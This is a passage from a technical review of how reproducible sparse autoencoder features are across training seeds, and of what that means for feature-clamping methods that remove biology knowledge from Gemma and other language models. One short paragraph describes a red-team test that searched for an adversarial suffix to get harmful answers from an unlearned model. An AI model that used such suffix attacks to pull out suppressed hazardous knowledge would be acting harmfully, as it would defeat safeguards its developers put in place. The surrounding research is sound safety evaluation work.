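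The SAE type is a plausible explanation, because their ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than their TopK ones. Dictionary size explains the difference less well. The SAE that Braun and colleagues compared across seeds had 46,080 features, about 26,000 of which still fired at the end of training, while the Pythia SAEs that shared only 42% of their features had 32,768. A lenient measure probably contributed too, since Braun and colleagues looked only at the decoder similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour.

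In the same paper, Braun and colleagues also trained ReLU SAEs "end to end", meaning that the loss measured how well the language model's final output was preserved, instead of how accurately the SAE rebuilt the activations. These SAEs learned quite different features with each seed. When the loss also covered the activations in later layers, the features were again similar across seeds. So ReLU with an L1 penalty is not enough to guarantee agreement, because the training objective also has to narrow down the solutions.

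### Reappearance across 96 SAEs

Comparing two SAEs shows only whether each feature has a match, so Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 to estimate how likely each feature is to reappear. Each was a TopK SAE with k = 64 and 16,384 features, trained on a billion tokens of activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. They kept the data order fixed, so only the starting weights differed.

They chose one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95. The reappearance probability of feature i is

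p_i = Pr( max over j of cos(d_i, d′_j) ≥ 0.7 )

where the d′_j are the decoder vectors of an SAE trained with a new seed. The estimate is the number of SAEs that contain a match, divided by 95. Its standard error is at most about 0.05, which is small enough to tell a feature that returns half the time from one that nearly always does.

The average estimate over all features was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimate is at least 0.95, and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, a stable feature has a match in at least 91 of the other SAEs, and an unstable one in at most four. By this definition, 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. The other 38% must have averaged a little over 0.6 for the overall mean to be 0.75. Although the distribution peaks at the two ends, there are almost four times as many of these intermediate features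 as unstable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement with other SAE types on the same layer. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that an SAE reproduces, so higher is better. HierarchicalTopK is an SAE variant that trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
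| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

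At about the same L0, the ReLU SAE has far more stable features than the TopK SAE but reconstructs the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 and the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 have nearly the same explained variance and their shares of stable features still differ by 14 points. JumpReLU is also more stable than TopK at equal reconstruction, which is mildly encouraging for the unlearning experiments that used Gemma Scope, whose SAEs use JumpReLU.

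Small differences in the table may not mean much. In another set of figures from the same paper, for TopK SAEs at the same layer and width, 45% of features are stable and 8% are unstable.

More training reduced the instability but didn't remove it. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of features fell and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly at the end. Training on more data could therefore make somewhat more features stable, but in this setup, going from the usual 1 billion tokens to 10 billion reduced the unstable share by only about two percentage points.

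### Other models and layers

The unlearning experiments mostly used Gemma 2 models, so the results for Gemma-2-2B are the most relevant. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features at three of its layers. They classed 4.2% of the features as unstable at layer 7, 1.3% at layer 12 and 0.5% at layer 18, and between 56% and 68% as stable. These figures are better than those for GPT-2, at least by a rule that does not use the encoder.

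Unlearning works best in early layers, where features tend to be the least stable. In GPT-2, the unstable share was 22% at layer 4, 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. Two of the main unlearning papers used layer 3 of Gemma 2, earlier than any Gemma layer that Gerasimov and colleagues tested. If the trend extends to earlier layers, the features used in those experiments would be less reproducible than features at layer 7. Some of the Pythia results don't follow this trend, however.

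The effect of width is less regular than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues found that making the dictionary four times as wide lowered the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. A smaller SAE may therefore not be more reproducible, and this needs to be checked on the model in question.

### A transformer with random weights

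Features could also reappear because of patterns in the text or the network's architecture, in which case SAEs would agree even on an untrained model. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by repeating the whole procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply and unstable features dominated over a wide range of matching thresholds. Stability therefore reflects something the language model learned in training.

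Automatic explanations did not separate the two cases nearly as well. Explanations for SAEs trained on the random GPT-2 could still score highly, although the SAEs' features did not reappear under another seed. Reappearance is therefore a useful check on the labels when selecting features to clamp, but it doesn't show whether clamping a feature will remove any knowledge, because that depends on what the feature does in the model.

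### Why 30% and 0.75 can both be right

A mean reappearance probability of 0.75 is closely related to a figure such as "30% shared", because averaging p_i over all features gives the expected share of an SAE's features that will appear in a single new SAE. For GPT-2, about 75% of features have a match in the new SAE, compared with 42% for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. This doesn't mean that 75% of features are stable, or that the average cosine similarity is 0.75.

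Part of the gap comes from the rule for counting a match. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to agree, a choice they describe as conservative. Jedryszek and Crook's results show that this requirement can remove most of the matches. It probably removed fewer in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, where encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated.

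The SAEs also differ. The 30% comes from an SAE with a dictionary eight times as wide as the one that produced the 0.75, trained on the output of a feedforward block in a much larger language model. The GPT-2 SAEs were trained on the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

Both groups trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, which allows a closer comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of the features at layer 7 were stable. Since each of these appears in at least 95% of the other SAEs, two of their SAEs must share at least 54% of their features on average. That is above 42%, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 30% and 75%. The published figures aren't enough to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the encoder requirement, the position in the network or the training setup.

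The two studies also agree that a large group of features nearly always reappears under another seed, while a smaller or comparable group almost never does. This split isn't visible in an average reappearance rate, whether 30% or 75%. For a particular unlearning experiment, the average matters less than which group the ten or twenty clamped features belong to.

### A disagreement about SAE types

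Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more stable than standard ReLU SAEs, the opposite of the ranking reported by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. They measured the mean similarity of features paired by the Hungarian algorithm, using only decoder vectors and no threshold. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs scored 0.82 and ReLU SAEs 0.47. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.79 and 0.57.

The most likely explanation is dead features, which have stopped firing. A dead feature no longer contributes to reconstruction, so training does little to move its decoder vector towards a direction that another SAE would also find. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many features that fired rarely or never, and these lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that revives features after they stop firing.

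The two results may therefore describe different sets of features. A ReLU SAE could have very reproducible features among those that fire and still score badly when the average includes dead features. Dead features don't matter for unlearning, because the selection step would never choose them. This explanation is probably right, but it would be rash to choose an SAE type for unlearning based on stability until someone scores both groups' SAEs by the same rule, with and without dead features.

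### How much depends on the threshold

Gerasimov and colleagues took the usual threshold of 0.7 from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which compared SAEs of different widths rather than different seeds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues used it there to identify which features of a larger SAE would add new information to a smaller one. On GPT-2, adding a feature tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction if its highest similarity to any feature already there was below 0.7. Above 0.7, adding it tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. For Gemma Scope, they chose a threshold of 0.4.

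A number chosen for that purpose need not be right for unlearning. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. If d is the original decoder vector, its counterpart is

d′ = 0.7 d + 0.71 u

where u is a vector of length one, perpendicular to d. Clamping the counterpart therefore moves the activation slightly further in the new direction u than in the original one. Whether the edit still works, and what it damages, depends on what u does to the model. A match at 0.95 would leave a much smaller perpendicular part, of 0.31.

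A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 works better as a test of whether paired features have the same meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of the paired features' explanations on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. They sampled only 20 pairs from each group, so these ratings can't identify the best threshold, but they suggest that meaning changes somewhere in that region.

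The threshold also affects comparisons between SAE types less than it affects absolute figures. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the stable share fell and the unstable share rose for every type. But ReLU remained the most stable, followed by JumpReLU, then TopK and BatchTopK, which stayed almost identical. A statement such as "ReLU features are more stable than TopK features on GPT-2" is therefore safer than "52% of TopK features are stable".

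The number of seeds affects the labels in a similar way. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same matching rule but trains three SAEs in its main experiments, and labels a feature stable if it has a match in both other SAEs. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.7 would pass that test about half the time, but would almost never count as stable with 95 comparisons.

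### Comparing scores with chance

Some similarity between two dictionaries is due to chance. Two random vectors in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but the best match for a given vector among F candidates will be noticeably closer than the average one. The expected cosine similarity of that best match is slightly below √(2 ln F / d). For 16,384 features in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.16.

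The similarity expected by chance is so far below 0.7 that chance matches contribute practically nothing to the shares reported by Paulo and Belrose or by Gerasimov and colleagues. Chance matters more for average similarities. Jedryszek and Crook's ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M had a mean best similarity of at most 0.32. Random dictionaries of the same size would reach about 0.18 in that model's 512 dimensions, so even 0.32, which may look like modest agreement, is less than twice the chance level.

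*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) proposes that researchers report every stability score alongside the score of random dictionaries on the same measure. In its experiments with small compute budgets, an SAE's reconstruction error could appear to have converged while the decoder similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found the same delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than a thousand epochs. It ended at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline, so the baseline must have been about 0.30. It is that high because the model has only 128 dimensions. A similarity of 0.73 is therefore weaker evidence of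 stability in a small model than in a large one, and raw scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

Liu also describes how measuring the score only once can overstate a training method's stability. Some methods restart dead features with new weights. In one such run, the agreement between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts.

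A random baseline takes little compute, because random dictionaries need no training. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, scores two random dictionaries of the same size alongside the trained ones. It also reports how well the activations of the matched features agree. This check is worth copying, because the null-calibration study found that longer training improved decoder agreement sooner than agreement in what the features did.

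A random dictionary is a suitable baseline only if the SAEs started from different weights. Two untrained SAEs with the same seed have a decoder similarity of 1. SAEs that share a seed, such as those in Gemma Scope, could therefore score far above the random baseline just because training left some of their features close to where they started.

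## Why seeds disagree and what they still share

Two SAEs can learn mostly different features and still reconstruct a model's activations about equally well. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and even the smallest training set gave only modestly worse reconstruction than the largest. But when they compared encoders and decoders together, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, matched features of the 500-million-token SAE.

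"Stable across seeds" can therefore refer to three different things:

- A *feature* is stable if each new SAE contains a close copy of it.
- A *subspace* is stable if a group of features in each SAE spans the same directions, so that sums and differences of either group's vectors can produce the same set of activations.
- A *function* is stable if each SAE does the same job equally well. The job may be reconstruction, or it may be removing certain knowledge with few side effects.

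If every feature matched exactly, the subspaces and functions would match too, but the reverse doesn't hold.

### An example in three dimensions

Suppose three dimensions of a model's activations carry virology, chemistry and history, one on each axis. The SAE from seed A learns the axes themselves:

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1)

The SAE from seed B learns the same axes after a half-turn around the diagonal:

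b₁ = (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), b₂ = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), b₃ = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)

All six vectors have length one, and the vectors within each set are perpendicular. The cosine similarity between a feature of A and a feature of B is either −0.333 or 0.667. At the usual threshold of 0.7, no feature of A has a match in B, although both sets span the whole space.

For the activation h = (6, 3, 3), A's features fire at 6, 3 and 3, while B's fire at 2, 5 and 5, and both SAEs rebuild h exactly. If an experimenter wants to remove virology, the obvious target in A is a₁. Its nearest counterparts in B are b₂ and b₃, which are tied, so the experimenter picks b₂.

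| Edit | Result with seed A | Result with seed B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero one feature | (0, 3, 3) | (2.7, 4.7, −0.3) |
| Clamp one feature to −30 | (−30, 3, 3) | (−17.3, 14.7, −20.3) |
| Zero all three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Clamp all three to −30 | (−30, −30, −30) | (−30, −30, −30) |

Zeroing one feature removes virology completely in A, but in B it leaves almost half of it and changes the other two subjects. Clamping makes the side effects much larger. In B, it lowers history even more than virology and raises chemistry almost fivefold.

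Zeroing all three features gives the same result for both seeds, as it would for any other features that span this space and rebuild h. The two results in the last row of the table agree only because both sets of vectors happen to add up to (1, 1, 1). Clamping a differently rotated basis would usually produce a different activation. When seeds share a subspace, we can therefore safely expect the same result from deleting the whole group of features, but not from the negative clamping that most SAE unlearning experiments use.

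### What sparsity can settle

In this example, A and B reconstruct h equally well, but sparsity can favour one over the other. A text about virology alone might have the activation (1, 0, 0), which A represents with one feature. To represent it exactly, B would need b₁ to fire at −1/3, but SAE features can't be negative. B's closest reconstruction is (0.89, 0.22, 0.22), which takes two features. Training would thus favour A if the three subjects often appeared separately, but would favour neither strongly if they almost always appeared together.

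Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which sparsity determines a dictionary's features, up to order and scale. Given enough suitable examples, two dictionaries must contain the same features if both reconstruct the data exactly with at most k features at a time and both satisfy the spark condition. A dictionary satisfies this condition if it cannot produce the same activation from two different sets of k or fewer feature activations.

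The number of examples that the theorem uses is

n = k · C(F, k)²

where F is the number of features and C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16,384 features and k = 64, n has more than 360 digits, whereas SAE training uses perhaps a billion tokens. Fewer examples may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Real SAEs also fail to reconstruct activations exactly. The theorem explains why seeds can agree, but it gives no assurance that a particular pair will.

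More data might not solve the problem either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will learn the same features as one trained on all of it. But they have to assume that the best solutions all contain the same features, in some order, and that training finds one of these solutions.

An SAE's width can make seeds disagree even when the true features are known. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 features recovered the true ones well, with a mean similarity of 0.95. Agreement between seeds was only 0.77, because several learned features could closely match the same true feature and each seed kept different ones. When SAEs with only 80 features had to represent 800 true ones, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement between seeds to 0.60.

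### Shared subspaces in trained SAEs

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared subspaces in their 96 GPT-2 SAEs. They began by measuring how many dimensions the stable and unstable features occupy. Their measure, effective rank, uses the singular values of the matrix of decoder vectors, which describe how far the vectors extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions:

ER = exp(−Σ q_k ln q_k)

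q_k is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. If the vectors extend equally in n directions and not at all in the others, the effective rank (ER) is n. When equal numbers of stable and unstable features were compared, the unstable features had an effective rank of roughly 500, about 0.65 times the model's 768 dimensions, and the stable features had an effective rank of roughly 620, or 0.81 times.

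They then took the main directions of one SAE's unstable features and found that these captured almost as much of another SAE's unstable features as that SAE's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors also worked nearly as well on another seed as on the one it was trained on. Unstable features therefore tend to occupy a characteristic region of activation space, even though individual ones rarely reappear across seeds.

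A random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would capture about 65% of the squared length of any set of vectors, so a large overlap at that size is weak evidence of shared structure. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report such a baseline for a different group of features, those that point partly along the direction in which activations vary most. In GPT-2, these features' subspaces overlapped by 0.68 across seeds, compared with 0.59 expected for random subspaces. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 0.36 and 0.04. The overlap therefore exceeds chance in both models, but by more in Qwen, even though its raw score is lower.

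Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a crowded subspace could cause instability by building artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the generic features almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. These features still spanned subspaces that agreed across seeds more than random subspaces would.

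The experiment shows that SAEs trained with different seeds can find the same subspace but different features within it, but rotation within the plane can't fully explain the difference. A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, so if each SAE had twenty features at random angles in that plane, 99.7% of them would have a match by chance. So either the learned features also differed outside the plane, or only a few of them were close to it.

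Accidental matches seem to be uncommon in real SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* compared when matched features fire in SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The activations of a stable feature and its best match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Features with many close neighbours also reappeared more often than isolated ones, contrary to the paper's original hypothesis, which was based on rotational freedom. A choice between equivalent bases may explain why some features don't reappear, but it doesn't describe the whole dictionary well. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

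### Concepts that need more than one feature

Seeds may also disagree because many concepts don't correspond to a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, colour and the day of the week. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curved, low-dimensional shape, or manifold, such as a loop for the days of the week. Moving an activation along this loop from Wednesday to Thursday changes the model's predictions smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the shape.

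An SAE can represent such a shape in several ways. A small group of features can span the space that contains it, with the whole group firing at every point, or each feature can cover one patch of the shape. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained fell between these two, with many overlapping features that each responded to part of the shape. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others carried information about the decade.

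Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should expect different seeds to produce different features, because different tilings can cover the same shape equally well. They infer this from the geometry. Their main experiments varied the type, width and sparsity of the SAEs and did not compare seeds. If they are right, a feature with no match in another SAE may still be a valid part of a concept that the other SAE has divided differently.

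Their account also predicts problems with editing single features. Pushing an activation along one feature's direction can move it off the curved shape, to values the model seldom produces. And if thirty features cover a subject, clamping ten may leave it intact wherever the other twenty fire. The others aren't easy to find, because features that cover neighbouring patches of the shape needn't have similar decoder vectors. In a comparison using colours, days and temperatures, decoder similarity failed to group the features correctly, but a measure of how often they fired together succeeded.

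Even if every seed produced the same feature, it might not be a basic unit of the model's knowledge. Leask and colleagues call units *canonical* if they are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller meaningful parts). They tested atomicity by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The smaller SAE rebuilt a feature for Albert Einstein from parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy and German. On average, it used about four parts per feature and explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors.

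Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini identified the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The parts left almost half the variance unexplained, so they don't fully account for the larger SAE's features. But they do suggest that a feature can reappear under every seed and still be a compound. Clamping a stable "smallpox" feature might then also affect whatever it shares with vaccination or colonial history.

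Leask and colleagues' results on SAE width challenge the idea that SAE features are complete and atomic, while the differences between seeds challenge the idea that they are unique. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. That view is compatible with successful unlearning, since an edit can work without targeting canonical units.

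### Do unstable features affect the model?

Disagreement about unstable features might not matter much if those features hardly affected the model. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by zero-ablating features. They compared random samples of N stable features with random samples of 4N unstable ones, because unstable features fire on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They drew ten samples for each value of N.

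Masking the unstable features reduced the explained variance only slightly, and next-token loss rose only modestly when Gerasimov and colleagues fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2. Masking a much smaller number of stable features worsened both measures much more. On general text, the reproducible features therefore contribute most to both reconstruction and next-token prediction.

In five language models, Delisle and Tan found what looks like the opposite: the features that the model seemed to need most were the least likely to reappear in an SAE trained with another seed. They trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, usually with five seeds per model, and ranked each SAE's features by importance. In the five models (GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three sizes of Pythia), only 5–11% of the 50 most important features had a match under another seed, compared with 47–63% of all features.

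They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions and at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. Because of these values, one direction, the first principal component, accounts for most of the variance in the activations (97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B). An SAE has to reproduce this direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways.

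Call the dominant direction v, and let u be perpendicular to it. One SAE might use a single feature that points along v. Another might use two features:

d₊ = 0.5 v + 0.87 u

d₋ = 0.5 v − 0.87 u

When both fire at 100, the sideways parts cancel and the sum is 100 v. A third SAE could do the same with another perpendicular direction, u′, and its features would have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with d₊ and d₋. All three reconstructions are perfect. But if an experimenter zeroes d₊ alone, the reconstruction becomes 50 v − 87 u, with half the signal and a large sideways error.

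A feature can therefore look important because removing it breaks a cancellation. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top feature's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant direction. In the four models they highlight, this caused 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. Only about 1% of features took part in these cancellations, but they filled the top of the rankings. When Delisle and Tan excluded from the ranking any feature that pointed even slightly along the dominant direction, 77.5–96% of the new top 50 reappeared.

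The same mechanism helps explain why an L1 penalty makes features more reproducible. In the example, the pair needs a total activation of 200 to do what one aligned feature does with 100. A TopK SAE isn't penalised for the extra activation, but an L1 penalty grows with it and so favours the single feature. Adding such a penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs raised the share of reappearing top-50 features from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%.

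### Two definitions of importance

The masking experiment and the massive-activations study both set features to zero and measure the effect, but they do so in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues sort features by stability, mask random groups, and compare the total damage. Delisle and Tan zero one feature at a time, rank features by the increase in next-token loss, and then check the stability of the top 50. A few very damaging unstable features could dominate the top 50 even if most unstable features did very little. Across all features, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility, of 0.11 to 0.19.

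The activations probably differed as well. The GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues used explained 89% of the variance. If one direction had carried 97% of the variance and the SAEs had reproduced it almost exactly, they would have explained more than 97%. That direction therefore can't have dominated their measurements in the same way, perhaps because of how they scaled the activations or which token positions they included. The two results are compatible, but "unstable features don't matter" is too broad a summary of the masking experiment.

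The result also depends on what replaces the feature's activation. On GPT-2, the top 50 features ranked by the effect of zeroing them had a sharing rate of 5.5%. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each positive activation with another positive value from the same feature, the top 50 by that measure had a sharing rate of 83%. Negative clamping moves activations further than zeroing does, so the 5.5% figure is probably more relevant to unlearning.

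The evidence is more reassuring for Gemma 2, the model family used in most unlearning experiments. The dominant direction is weaker in these models, and the 50 most important features had sharing rates of 87% in the 2B model and 92% in the 9B model, compared with 58% for their whole dictionaries. However, these measurements come from middle layers, while the main unlearning experiments on Gemma 2 used layers 3 and 7.

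Even in Gemma, the sharing rate depends on how features are ranked. When Delisle and Tan estimated importance by multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient of the loss, the top-50 sharing rate fell to 45.5% in the 2B model and 16% in the 9B model. Features selected by their estimated contribution to an answer, as in Farrell and colleagues' work on gemma-2b-it, could therefore depend more on the seed than the zeroing results suggest.

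### Features for a specialised subject

Neither definition of importance is a good measure of how much a feature matters for a subject such as virology, because both average the loss over general text. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000, and zeroing it raises the loss on each of those tokens by 1 nat, which cuts the probability of the correct next token by almost two-thirds. The average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.0001 nats. The feature would look negligible in the masking experiment and be unlikely to reach the top 50, yet it might determine the model's answers to many virology questions.

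Rare subjects may also get less than their share of the dictionary. In simulations by Song and colleagues, the number of features an SAE devoted to a topic grew roughly as the topic's frequency to the power 1.4, so a topic ten times rarer would get about a twenty-fifth as many features. If a topic has too few features to represent everything in it, SAEs trained with different seeds may combine or omit different parts.

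But rarity alone doesn't make a feature unstable. The neighbour-crowding study tested how well firing frequency separates stable from unstable features, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia-70M and about 0.5 on GPT-2. However, the test excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, which could include many that respond only to virology.

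A feature's content may be a better guide. When Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the features, 39% of the descriptions of unstable features mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable ones. One unstable feature fired on words containing "bro" or "bron" in medical or anatomical contexts. Biological terms share many word fragments, so a feature like this could fire often on a forget set and rarely on Wikipedia without representing any particular biological knowledge. A feature for a broader idea, such as how infections spread, would be more likely to reappear across seeds, though stable features can also represent single words.

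## How a change of features would reach the unlearning score

The concern that SAE unlearning depends on the training seed rests on three premises:

1. Training an SAE with another seed gives different features.
2. The unlearning score depends on which features the experimenter clamps.
3. Clamping several features together doesn't average the differences away.

The unlearning score varies with the seed if features differ between seeds, the score depends on which features are chosen, and the differences don't average out. Many measurements show that the first premise is true, but the evidence for the second is mixed. The third is mostly inference, because the relevant experiments used one SAE at a time. Even if all three are true, the variation could be small.

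### From a whole dictionary to ten features

Gerasimov and colleagues found an average reappearance probability of 0.75 across a whole dictionary in GPT-2, whereas an unlearning experiment clamps ten or twenty features on one subject. If each of ten selected features independently has a 0.75 chance of a match in a retrained SAE, an average of 7.5 will have a match, but all ten will have one in only 6% of retrained SAEs (0.75¹⁰). Even if the selected features were very stable, each with a 0.95 chance, at least one would lack a match in 40% of retrained SAEs (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

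The features' real chances of reappearing are probably not independent, and features about biology may be more or less stable than average. Still, a new seed would probably change at least part of the list. It is harder to tell whether that would noticeably change the score.

### Random decoder vectors

Farrell and colleagues ran a control that separates the effect of the encoder, which determines where an edit happens, from the effect of the decoder vector, which determines the direction of the edit. They did so because Arditi and Chughtai had found that removing a single direction from the activations of a model fine-tuned with RMU restores much of the lost knowledge. This suggests that RMU works partly by detecting harmful prompts and then adding a large vector that drowns out the normal computation. An SAE edit might work the same way, with the encoder detecting the prompts and almost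 any large vector disrupting the computation.

In the control, the selected features still determined where the edit happened. But whenever one of them fired, Farrell and colleagues clamped a different, randomly chosen feature to a large negative value. The usual edit and the control are roughly

Δĥ = −c d_i (usual)

Δĥ = −c d_r (control)

where d_i is the decoder vector of the selected feature and d_r that of the random one. The edit therefore hits the same tokens in both cases but pushes in different directions.

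In gemma-2-2b-it, random vectors used in place of the top ten features of the layer-3 SAE removed much less biology knowledge than the real features did, and they raised the loss on web text more. In gemma-2b-it, with the layer-9 SAE, random vectors worked as well as the real features.

The gemma-2-2b-it result supports the second premise, since changing the decoder vectors changed the outcome. However, the control made an extreme change by replacing all ten vectors with unrelated ones. A retrained SAE would probably contain close matches for some of the ten features and rough matches for others. The control doesn't show how much unlearning would be lost if three features were missing, or if each vector were rotated by 30 degrees.

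The gemma-2b-it result makes differences between seeds less of a concern. If the direction of the push hardly matters, it also hardly matters that another seed would give different decoder vectors. A retrained SAE would only need features that fire on the same biology questions. But the same result undermines the claim that these particular features carry the knowledge, so anyone who cites it to dismiss the problem of seeds has to give up that claim. The edit would be closer to a filter that detects biology questions and disrupts the model's answers, which may still be useful to a company that controls access to its model.

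Besides the differences in SAE, layer and selection method, the gemma-2b-it experiment tested the selected features and their random replacements differently. Farrell and colleagues had selected features that did not lower the model's MMLU score when clamped in the usual way, but they judged the replacements by biology accuracy and loss on web text. The comparison therefore would not show whether the replacements damaged MMLU performance. Each random replacement was also a vector from another feature of the same SAE, rather than an arbitrary direction.

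### Other evidence that direction may not matter

The success of Refusal Clamp, in which biology features only trigger a push on a refusal feature, fits the tripwire account. Khoriaty and colleagues also searched for a suffix that would make the edited model give a harmful answer. The model kept producing gibberish, as did the RMU model. One would expect gibberish from a disrupted computation, whereas a model that merely lacked the knowledge could still write fluent wrong answers. They tried the attack on only one question, so this is a hint at most.

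*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has stronger evidence, though for a different kind of edit. It used RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about an entity and leave others alone, such as making a model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. In Gemma-2-2B, ordinary BatchTopK SAEs scored about 0.72–0.74, while SAEs whose decoder vectors were frozen at random values scored 0.57–0.62. Learning the decoder directions therefore helped, but SAEs with random directions still reached most of the score.

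The RAVEL result doesn't carry over directly to unlearning. In RAVEL, an optimiser learns which of the SAE's 73,728 features to change, and it can compensate for poor directions by choosing a good combination. The usual unlearning procedure selects features by firing rate alone, so it is less able to compensate, and its results could depend more on the particular dictionary.

### Small differences in the encoder

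Differences between encoders can matter even if the decoder vectors match, because clamping applies only when a feature's activation exceeds a threshold. In the original procedure, that threshold is 0. With a clamp strength of 100, the procedure leaves an activation of 0 unchanged but sets an activation of 0.1 to −100, a change of 100.1. A tiny difference between two encoders can therefore decide whether a token gets the full edit or none. Khoriaty and colleagues' methods use a slightly higher threshold, but small differences near it can have the same effect.

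In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) compared seeds and found that many features sit close to this switch. Li trained TopK SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. For each seed, Li computed an attribution graph, a table of how strongly each feature at one layer affects each feature at the next. Li then tried to rebuild one seed's graph from another's by writing each feature vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from the other seed.

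For the features that fired in the first SAE, this recovered 85% of the graph (measured by squared size) when Li used every feature of the second SAE, but only 47% when Li used just those that fired there. Adding back the tenth of the silent features nearest to firing closed 73% of that gap. The second SAE therefore often had suitable directions, but their features fell just short of firing, so an edit that applies only when a feature fires would miss them.

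This may be less of a problem for the Gemma Scope SAEs used in most unlearning experiments, because their JumpReLU features don't displace one another from the active set as TopK features do. Li found that features entering the active set accounted for only 8% of an intervention's effect on the model's output in a grammar task, so changes in which features fire can be nearly harmless by themselves. Negative clamping makes these changes more serious because it sets a feature to a large negative value when it fires.

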